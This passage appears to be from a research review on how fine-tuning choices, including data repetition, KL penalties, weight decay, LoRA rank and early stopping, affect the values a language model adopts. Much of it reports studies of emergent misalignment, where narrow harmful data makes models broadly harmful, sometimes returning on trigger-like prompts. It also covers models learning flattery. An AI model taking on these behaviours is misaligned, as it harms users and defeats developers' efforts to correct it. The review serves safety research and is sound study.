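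Models with less alignment to forget provide a better test of whether forgetting explains the misalignment. Wang and Dupré la Tour's group used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal one. Two of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein found misaligned with one seed were base models, which had no instruction tuning. But the effect was smaller in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base than in the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, so forgetting may still contribute.

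Zhang and colleagues compared the insecure version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with its base model question by question. If the insecure model had simply reverted to the base model's behavior, their scores should match closely. On a prompt from a user who was fed up with their husband, the base model scored 68 for harmlessness and the insecure model 94. On a prompt from a user who wanted to make a quick buck, written in a code-like template, the base model scored 96 and the insecure model 74. The comparison is rough because base models follow instructions poorly, but simple reversion would not predict differences in both directions.

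However, the same group found that training on the most upvoted chemistry answers from a public forum also caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones. Fine-tuning itself therefore seems to cause some of the deterioration, and harmful content adds to it. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar split. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code, but their initial alignment did not predict how much worse they became than copies trained on secure code.

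Forgetting also complicates the evidence on timing. A late fall in alignment could mean that the model has switched to a broad harmful rule, or that its earlier behavior has gradually eroded, as representations did in the networks Luo's group studied. Comparing each checkpoint with a copy trained on secure code controls for the forgetting that any code would cause, but not for any additional forgetting specific to harmful code.

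### From harmful values to intended ones

There is some evidence that training on good advice about a narrow topic might make a model good in general, much as bad advice about cars can make it harmful in general. Wang and Dupré la Tour's group took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice, which has little to do with code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

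That model may have been recovering values that much longer training had already given it, so a brief correction doesn't show that a model would adopt a value it never had. Rao and colleagues also saw misalignment disappear within 40 safe examples in their financial experiments, and the model then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

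There is also reason to expect intended values to spread less easily. Most of the characters a model has learned about would be unlikely to give advice that would wreck someone's brakes, so a few thousand such examples are strong evidence for a malicious or reckless character. A correct and polite answer to a user who is right is much weaker evidence, because an honest assistant and a flatterer would both give it.

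## Experiments on repetition and dataset size

A developer whose data fits two values could train on the same examples more times or collect more examples like them. If the data fits both values equally well, Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect either approach to help. But gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule, and in several experiments models kept improving on new cases as they trained repeatedly on the same examples. Nearly all of these experiments measured answer quality or reasoning accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

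### InstructGPT and LIMA

Developers usually hold some examples back from training and track the loss on them, called the validation loss. A rising validation loss is the standard sign of overfitting and a common reason to stop training, but in two early projects, stopping at that point would have been too soon.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised models for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. The models overfitted after one epoch, as measured by validation loss, but more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so they chose the final model by its reward-model score.

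Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. As training continued, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose on held-out answers, but so did the quality of its own answers, as judged by ChatGPT. Because perplexity was no guide to quality, the researchers picked checkpoints by hand, using a development set of 50 prompts kept separate from the final test. The checkpoints they judged best came from epochs 5 to 10, late in training but before the end.

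The loss can rise while answers improve because it compares the model with one reference answer when several may be good. Suppose a reply could begin equally well with either of two words, and each begins half of the reference answers. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on that word. A model that gives one word 0.99 and the other 0.01 has an average loss of 2.3, even though both words are good.

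### The repetition advantage

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied repetition more systematically. They fine-tuned three base models on long written reasoning, using datasets of 200 to 51,200 examples and between 1 and 256 epochs. With one example per update, the number of updates is

$$U = \text{epochs} \times \text{examples}$$

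The group kept $U$ at or below 51,200. They could then compare one pass over 51,200 examples with two passes over 25,600, and so on, at the same number of updates. Each combination of dataset size and number of passes was a separate run from the base model with its own learning-rate schedule. The group tested the models on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

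| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

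*Average accuracy on the three tests after 51,200 updates (Kopiczko and colleagues).*

Olmo3-7B's accuracy more than doubled between 1 and 32 epochs, while its validation loss rose substantially. Its accuracy stopped improving once it had nearly memorized the training text. Qwen3-4B memorized faster, and its accuracy peaked at 8 epochs and then fell sharply. The table can't show whether extra repetition or the shrinking dataset caused that decline, because the number of epochs and the dataset size both change from row to row.

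A second experiment varied repetition and dataset size separately. The group trained Olmo3-7B on mathematical solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model. With the same 1,600 examples, going from 4 to 16 epochs raised average accuracy from 22.1% to 35.5%. At 16 epochs, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised it from 26.1% to 35.5%. When a much weaker model had written the solutions, more epochs still helped, but at 16 epochs the extra examples made almost no difference (20.6% against 20.8%).

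Olmo3-7B did about as well when trained for 16 epochs on solutions with wrong final answers as when trained on solutions with correct ones. The group suggests that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may be useful to learn from. They also suggest that repetition mostly brings out abilities the model already had.

### Learning to finish an answer

A large part of the gain may come from models finishing more of their answers, rather than from better reasoning. A model had to finish an answer to get credit for it, and the group cut answers off at 30,000 tokens. Models trained for one epoch finished 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% for models trained for 32 epochs.

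Overall accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. The group report both for Olmo3-7B on GPQA:

| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| 4 | 62% | 46% | 28% |
| 16 | 99% | 41% | 40% |

The whole improvement on this test comes from finishing more answers, so it can be explained without better reasoning. But the reasoning may also have improved. If the one-epoch model finished mainly the easier questions, then getting 41% of nearly all questions right would be real progress.

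Models can quickly learn to end short answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, includes an exercise in which a small base model rambles at first but, after a few hundred training steps, gives concise answers that end properly. Ending a long chain of reasoning is evidently harder, since one pass over 51,200 examples was not enough.

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) found a similar change in when a model reasons. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematical problems. The model reasoned without prompting in 39% of its answers before training and in all of its answers afterwards. When made to reason, it was right about 95% of the time both before and after training.

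### Why this isn't grokking

Grokking and the repetition advantage both involve many passes over a small dataset. In the arithmetic experiments, accuracy on new questions rises long after the network has fitted its training data, but in the experiments by Kopiczko's group, accuracy rises while the model is still memorizing and stops rising once memorization is complete.

When a network groks, its loss on held-out examples falls because it now gives high probability to the right answers, but in the repetition experiments this loss rose. The idea of a critical dataset size, below which networks are supposed to memorize rather than generalize, also suggests that the smaller datasets should give worse results.

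The usual mechanism for a late switch doesn't apply either. Kopiczko and colleagues set weight decay to zero, so no explicit penalty could gradually replace a memorizing circuit with a more efficient one. Gradient descent might favour small weights without such a penalty, but the results show no sign of a late switch for this to explain. They also come from the ends of separate runs, each with a single seed, so they don't show how any one model changes during training.

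### Over-memorization

Repeating training data may make a model worse elsewhere even if its accuracy on a familiar test doesn't change. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines "over-memorization" as a state in which a model has memorized its training data excessively and has high perplexity on test solutions, but still gets the final answers right.

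The main comparison was between checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B after 3 and 10 epochs of fine-tuning on 100,000 mathematical examples. Perplexity on the test solutions was about 4.5 times as high after 10 epochs as after 3.

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a familiar kind of test (GSM8K) | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less familiar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K with a harmless sentence added to the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
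| Calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | 0.145 | 0.204 |

*Results from Ruan and colleagues.*

The losses in accuracy are small and come from one pair of checkpoints, and accuracy rose on one of the six less familiar tests. The later model's answers were also less varied, so sampling several answers to the same question was less likely to produce a correct one.

The loss function explains the loss of variety. If $z_j$ is the logit for token $j$, $p_j$ its probability and $y$ the token in the demonstration, then

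$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y]$$

Each update raises the demonstrated token's logit and lowers all the others, including those of tokens that would begin an equally good solution. After many passes over the same text, the model therefore assigns very high probability to one way of writing an answer.

Ruan's group found the same pattern with 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, so it isn't limited to tiny datasets. They also found it in general instruction-following. A model trained on 10,000 examples had its lowest perplexity after one epoch, but a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's more often after six epochs (11.6% of the time) than after one (5.9%). That agrees with what Ouyang's and Zhou's groups had seen.

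The choice of test can change which checkpoint looks best. In another comparison with LoRA, the best checkpoint was from epoch 9 on familiar mathematics but from epoch 1 on less familiar tests. Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four epochs in general, whereas Kopiczko's group recommend repeating the data until the model has memorized it. They may disagree partly because Ruan's models were learning much shorter solutions, so they probably had less to gain from learning to finish them.

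Results from commercial fine-tuning give less support for heavy repetition. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used datasets from four customers of the AI infrastructure company Baseten. Validation loss rose after about two epochs. They report that judged quality didn't improve after that and general instruction-following declined. Adding new examples lowered the loss but didn't raise the best number of epochs above about two.

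Repetition can also do harm that appears only in later training. Sheikh compared three models after the same number of updates. One was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and one on 4,480 solutions once each. The third was trained on the same 579 problems about eight times each, but with a new solution each time. All three scored about 95%. Sheikh then trained each model for one epoch on everyday instructions, continuing the same LoRA weights. The first model's score fell to 86.0%, while the others stayed at about 95%.

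Because the third model was trained on equally few problems, it shows that repeating the text caused the damage. The ability wasn't gone, however, since in a harsher version of the later training, five updates on reasoning data restored nearly all of what the first model had lost. The effect had the same direction across runs, but its size varied almost fivefold.

Sheikh's results also suggest a limit to the advantage of repetition. On a skill the base model lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, the model trained on repeated solutions scored 37.9%, while the model that saw more solutions once each scored 66.3%. Repetition may be better at bringing out what a model can already do than at teaching it something new. It is unknown whether a value learned by repetition is similarly fragile, but a test at the end of fine-tuning could miss that fragility.

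### Four kinds of more data

"More data" can mean several changes to the 1,000 conversations in the honesty example, and they should affect the model differently.

| What increases | Example | Expected effect on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples | 10,000 conversations with users who are right | None by Bayes' rule |
| Variety | 1,000 conversations on many subjects instead of one | May favour a general rule, but not a particular one |
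| Disambiguating examples | 20 conversations in which the reply corrects the user | Favours honesty |
| Passes | The same 1,000 conversations 16 times | None by Bayes' rule, though training may still change the model |

The effect of increasing the number of ambiguous examples has had the least direct testing. When models predicted a user's values from choices in the prompt, their predictions didn't improve between 5 and 40 examples. The midtraining data sweep varied the amount of fine-tuning data, but that data wasn't designed to be ambiguous. Other value experiments keep the amount fixed. Liu and colleagues, for example, generated 5,000 prompts for each value in their SFT data. For general helpfulness, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of examples up to 16-fold and saw no improvement in a 7-billion-parameter model.

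Variety did help in that study. With 2,000 examples each, varied questions from Stack Exchange gave better results than "how to" questions from wikiHow, though the two sites also differ in other ways. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared instruction datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 examples. Larger datasets generally gave better results, but some smaller, more varied ones beat larger ones.

There is less evidence on how variety affects the values a model learns. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes collections of documents meant to stop misalignment from spreading when reinforcement learning rewards risky advice. Only the collection with the widest range of topics worked with every seed. The researchers suggest that variety may be why, but the collections also differed in content. In the grammar experiments, variety made models commit to a general rule but didn't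 determine which one, so it could just as well help a model generalize agreeableness as the intended value.

Disambiguating examples have the clearest effect. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts containing two, four or eight demonstrations, either all ambiguous or all informative about the right rule. The informative demonstrations gave higher accuracy on both tasks and with both Qwen models, and the difference generally grew with the number of demonstrations. Disambiguating examples also have an effect in fine-tuning, both on grammar (in the inoculation results) and on values. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of their dispatch examples, the model's choices changed almost completely.

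A few examples of a kind the dataset lacks can also improve a model more than thousands of the kind it already has. Zhou's group added 30 multi-turn conversations to their 1,000 single-turn examples, and the share of excellent replies in long conversations rose from 45% to 76%.

Training examples with the same label can have very different effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much each harmful training example contributed to broad misalignment. Training on one selected 5% of the harmful data produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while training on another 5% produced a rate of only 20%.

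### More passes and values

LIMA gives a small indication of what many passes over a few value-related examples can do. Its training data had 13 replies that fully or partly refused a harmful request. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address but gave dosage advice to a user who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog. It was more likely to fail when the bad intention was implicit, as one would expect if it had learned to refuse requests that sound harmful. The researchers didn't compare these answers across epochs, so it's unclear whether more or fewer passes would have helped.

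Of the recent work, *BLOCK-EM* comes closest to both varying the number of passes and measuring values. It trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. After one epoch, about 40% of the model's answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned. At a strong setting, the penalty described earlier on 20 internal features reduced this to 2.8% but made more answers incoherent. The penalty's effect faded with further epochs.

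For one epoch, the penalty kept the model close to the narrow rule of giving bad financial advice, but further epochs moved it towards being harmful in general. The model thus changed late from one generalization of the data to another, though in the harmful direction and only after researchers had blocked its usual way of generalizing.

They also investigated how the misalignment returned. It still returned when they froze all the layers after the one they had penalized, so the model didn't need to change those later layers. When they searched the penalized layer again, they found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalizing these as well kept the rate of misalignment lower. The extra passes seem to have let the model learn another way to represent the same broad rule.

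In ordinary SFT, by contrast, the stances that Bhatia's group measured over three epochs mostly changed early and then stayed the same. But neither their data nor the financial advice contained an intended value that the model could adopt late. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have taken examples that fit both an intended value and a surface rule, varied only the number of passes, and tested whether the model followed the value or the rule.

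## Experiments on regularization

Regularization can favour one value over another when the data fits both, whereas more passes and more ambiguous examples add no new basis for choosing between them. A regularizer is any part of the training method that favours some solutions over others regardless of how well they fit the data. Developers usually choose regularizers for other purposes, such as preventing overfitting, but their choice can also affect which value the model adopts. Weight decay favours the value that needs smaller weights. A KL penalty favours whatever the reference model already does, good or bad. Low-rank fine-tuning rules out some changes, and early stopping favours what the model learns first.

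### What a KL penalty preserves

PPO's objective, the average reward minus a KL penalty, has a best solution that we can work out exactly. Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The probabilities of all responses must sum to one, so we add that constraint with a multiplier $\mu$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \mu\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)-1\Big)$$

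At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right) + \mu = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\mu$ are the same for every response, solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the result derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

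The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains, so this is the only optimum. When we compare two responses, $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

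Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the reference model gives a flattering reply four times as often as a candid one. If both replies earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1 for any $\beta$.

If the candid reply earns 0.2 more and $\beta$ is 0.1, its odds are multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Of these two replies, the model then gives the candid one 65% of the time instead of 20%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same reward difference raises the share only to 27%. $\beta$ determines how much a difference in reward changes the odds, but no setting changes them when the rewards are equal. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model's odds as the prior.

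However, the formula compares responses, not the rules that produce them, and it applies only to training prompts. In the honesty example, the two values never lead to different replies in training, so what the model later says to a user who is wrong depends on how its new weights generalize. The formula is more useful when the values lead to different replies on some training prompts but the reward model scores both replies equally, perhaps because it was trained on ambiguous pairs.

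### Changing β in preference tuning

The PPO results of Bhatia and colleagues fit the formula, since stances moved further when the KL penalty was weaker. Their report that smaller values of $\beta$ in DPO keep the model closer to the reference is harder to accept, because the DPO loss implies that a smaller $\beta$ moves the model further away once training has fitted the pairs. To give the chosen response a 95% probability of winning, $\beta$ times the gap between the two log ratios must reach $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. The gap must therefore be about 29 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only about 6 when $\beta$ is 0.5.

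A short run could behave differently, because the first DPO gradient is proportional to $\beta$. But optimizers such as Adam largely cancel differences in gradient scale, so this may not explain the result. For SimPO, changing the required margin had little effect on how far or how quickly stances moved. None of these experiments used pairs that fitted two values, so they show how strongly regularization resists a clear signal, but not which value it favors when the data fits both.

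### A KL penalty against broad misalignment

The clearest test of how a KL penalty affects generalization uses narrow harmful data, which fits both a narrow rule and a broad one. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets, with and without a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on the training data.

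| Training data | Broad, no penalty | Broad, KL penalty | Narrow, no penalty | Narrow, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

*Misaligned answers to general questions (broad) and to questions like those in training (narrow), from single runs by Kaczér and colleagues.*

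The penalty removed about nine tenths of the broad misalignment on every dataset, but it also removed between a third and three fifths of the narrow behaviour, so some of the benefit may come from the model learning less. The defence may also be temporary, since Kaczér's group cite earlier work in which misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

They also tested harmless tasks, including arithmetic with the meanings of the operator symbols swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. But the penalty did not prevent all learning. On reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy rose from zero to 45% with the penalty, slightly more than without it.

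The difference may come from how confidently the original model favoured another answer. Moving all the probability to one reply gives a KL divergence of $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ from the original model. That is 1.6 if the reply started at 20%, but 13.8 if it started at one in a million. If values behave similarly, a KL penalty would still allow training to correct a model that flatters users most of the time, but could make it very hard to correct one that almost always does.

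The penalty's effect also depends on what it targets. Penalizing changes in the model's internal activations, at the strength Kaczér's group chose, had almost no effect on broad misalignment.

Adding a few well-chosen examples worked better than any penalty on outputs or activations. The group selected harmless conversations that misaligned models found much less likely than the aligned model did, and mixed them into the training data at 5%. These examples contradict the broad rule but fit the narrow one. With the legal data, broad misalignment fell to 0.8% while narrow misalignment stayed at 21.7%. However, Dubiński's experiments show that misalignment can seem to disappear after good data is mixed in, then return when a prompt resembles the harmful examples.

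### Why on-policy reinforcement learning stays close to its starting model

Some training methods keep a model near its starting point without an explicit penalty. On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just produced, whereas SFT trains it on responses from elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability than those trained with SFT.

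To find out why, they built a small task with many equally good solutions. A network had to identify handwritten digits as odd or even, and for an image of an even digit, any even label counted as correct. The SFT labels used one arbitrary choice among the correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewarded all of them. Regardless of the method, forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task ($R^2 = 0.96$). The relationship was weaker in the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$).

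SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original model's own predictions, so SFT does not inevitably forget more. Learning from wrong answers did not explain the difference in forgetting either. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers did about as well as one that also learned from wrong ones, while SimPO, which uses wrong answers from another model, behaved like SFT.

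Shenfeld and colleagues' theoretical explanation is closely related to the KL optimum. They prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the fully rewarded solution closest to the starting model. Suppose a model gives a flattering reply 40% of the time, a candid one 10% and an unacceptable one 50%, and the first two earn equal reward. If we discard the unacceptable replies and retrain the model to match the rest, it becomes flattering 80% of the time and candid 20%, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. SFT on candid demonstrations would instead push the model towards candour whatever its original odds.

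Ordinary gradient steps may not preserve the odds so neatly. In a simple model with a separate logit for each reply, each step changes the logit of reply $i$ in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is its probability and $\bar r$ the average reward. The flattering and candid replies earn the same reward, but the flattering one is more common, so its logit rises faster. In the example, the odds grow from 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1 by the time 90% of replies are acceptable, and to about 30 to 1 by 99%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the objective itself. A KL penalty only counteracts it, and needs careful tuning. Without one, reinforcement learning can strengthen whichever of two equally rewarded behaviours is already more common.

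This calculation may explain the dispatch experiments by Baines's group, in which the charter and price always favoured the same crew during training. When a model reasons in writing, an argument from the charter and an argument from price are different responses that earn the same reward, so training can preserve the model's tendency to use one of them. Without written reasoning, the only rewarded response is the crew's name, and nothing in its reward or odds keeps the model using the charter. The midtrained models did keep more of their preference for the charter when they reasoned in writing, but Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation.

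### Forgetting and task accuracy are not values

Most comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning don't measure values. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tested models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the images. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to the new versions, while those trained with SFT tended to memorize the training rules. The models still needed SFT before reinforcement learning to give their answers a stable format. The study measured accuracy on tasks with a known goal, so it doesn't show which of two goals a model would adopt.

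Later work qualifies the advantage of reinforcement learning:

- In simulations with simple bell-shaped distributions, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT can forget less if the starting model has only one main way of responding. With several, which is probably closer to a language model, reinforcement learning forgot less.
- *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens all the valid strategies a model already has, while SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. But SFT did better on one set of science questions for a model whose demonstrations came from a related model.
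- *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap in vision-language models partly to the training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close it.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also challenges the claim that KL divergence explains forgetting. The outputs of the model trained with reinforcement learning moved further in KL divergence than those of the SFT model, but its internal circuits changed less and it kept more of its earlier ability. A small change in outputs on the new task may therefore be a poor guide to what else has changed.

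Evidence on harmful behaviour also shows that on-policy training alone is not protective. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on harmless prompts with a misaligned teacher. In SFT, the student copied the teacher's responses. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own responses, and the teacher only scored each token by the probability it gave that token. The student picked up more misalignment from on-policy distillation than from SFT. Staying close to the starting model evidently helps little if the training signal consistently favours a different value.

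### Weight decay and distance from the starting weights

In the main theory of grokking, weight decay drives the late switch, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied weight decay in fine-tuning and tested which of two values a model adopted. Bhatia's group turned it off for SFT and PPO, so their results don't show its effect.

Weight decay would probably have done little in a run like theirs anyway. Common optimizers apply it as in the ridge regression proof, multiplying the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. With their SFT learning rate ($\eta$) of 0.00002 and weight decay ($\lambda$) of 0.1, this would shrink a weight by at most 1.2% over 6,000 steps. In the ridge regression experiments, weights shrank 50 times as fast per step, and generalization still took at least 12,000 steps. Fine-tuning would need at least 600,000 steps to shrink the weights as much.

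The closest available experiment penalizes distance from the starting weights instead of distance from zero. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with the loss

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

where $\theta_0$ denotes the starting weights. As they raised $\lambda$ from zero to 0.01, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. Broad misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% throughout. The penalty stopped the model from learning the narrow habit without pushing it towards the broad one. This was a single seed, and because the unpenalized model wasn't broadly misaligned either, the experiment can't show whether such a penalty would prevent broad misalignment.

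Small changes in weights don't guarantee small changes in behaviour. In Shenfeld's digit task, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58, much less well than KL divergence did. A penalty on weights and a penalty on outputs could therefore favour different values.

### Low-rank updates and changes of character

LoRA limits the kind of change fine-tuning can make to a model, as well as the size of that change. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) of FAR.AI proposed that this limit encourages broad changes of character. A low-rank update has little room to build new features for a specific task, so the easiest way to make a model write insecure code may be to strengthen a malicious character it already represents, which Cundy compares to method acting.

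The hypothesis predicts little misalignment at very low ranks, where the model can hardly learn anything, or at very high ranks, where it can learn the specific skill. Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds per rank. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose, while misalignment peaked at around rank 50 and then declined.

The evidence is noisy. Misalignment was only around 2%, and most of the pattern came from two test questions. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, which a constraint on rank alone wouldn't explain. Models that learned the task better also tended to answer in code, which the judge often marked as incoherent and so excluded. Cundy couldn't test full fine-tuning because of memory limits.

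Drake and Eberstadt did run that comparison, on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

*Broad misalignment in the instruction-tuned model, one seed (Drake and Eberstadt).*

Across four further seeds on insecure code, misalignment averaged 3.4% with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, although LoRA produced almost none in one seed. The difference persisted when both methods used the same learning rate and training software. It also appeared in the base model, so it doesn't depend on instruction tuning.

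Among the LoRA models, broad misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. This partly supports Cundy's hypothesis, although there was no low-rank dip at that learning rate. The higher-rank models also fitted the data better, so rank may not be the only cause. But better fit doesn't explain the result for full fine-tuning, which ended with a higher training loss than LoRA and still caused almost no broad misalignment.

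The medical results show that full fine-tuning is not a general safeguard. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the model represents insecure code far enough from general malice for a flexible method to learn it separately, while bad medical advice is too close. They reached this explanation mainly by ruling out alternatives, and it may depend on the model, since the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions showed no peak at low ranks.

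If the hypothesis holds for good values, LoRA on a narrow set of honest replies could make a model more honest in general, because strengthening an existing character would be easier than building a narrow habit. But the same training could just as easily strengthen an agreeable character that gives the same replies. Nobody appears to have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on data that fits both characters.

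Blocking the unwanted character can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model's activations away from the misaligned character during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, broad misalignment rose from 19% to 28%, and from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Training seems to have pushed the weights further towards that character to compensate. Kaczér's group did the reverse, adding a malicious direction during training and removing it afterwards. This cut broad misalignment after training on the legal data from 25% to 1%.

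### Early stopping

Early stopping works as a regularizer because a model doesn't learn everything at the same speed. In linear regression with independent features, gradient descent from zero has learned roughly this share of a feature's final weight after $t$ steps:

$$1-e^{-\eta s t}$$

where $s$ is the variance of the feature. Suppose a surface feature has variance 9 and an intended one has variance 1. When the model has learned 95% of the surface feature's weight, it has learned only 28% of the intended one's. Stopping there favours the surface feature, and further training corrects the imbalance. But this depends on the features varying independently. If they always agree, as in perfectly ambiguous data, gradient starvation can keep the imbalance in place.

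Whether stopping early helps therefore depends on what the model would learn next. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, models trained with SFT and with reinforcement learning retained similar amounts of earlier ability when they had adapted only a little to the new task. With more training, the SFT models lost more of that ability each epoch, while the reinforcement learning models recovered after an initial drop. Stopping SFT early would have limited the loss, but this experiment also measured forgetting rather than values.

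The best stopping point varied considerably across the experiments on harmful data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, stopping just before broad misalignment appeared would have kept most of what the models learned from insecure code, but less than half of what they learned from medical advice. When Drake and Eberstadt used full fine-tuning on insecure code, broad misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at any checkpoint, so there was no phase of broad misalignment for early stopping to avoid.

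Stopping early can also prevent a model from reaching the intended generalization, as it would have in Murty's grammar experiments. Developers would need to run a disambiguating test at each checkpoint to tell whether a model has yet to learn the intended value or is starting to lose it.
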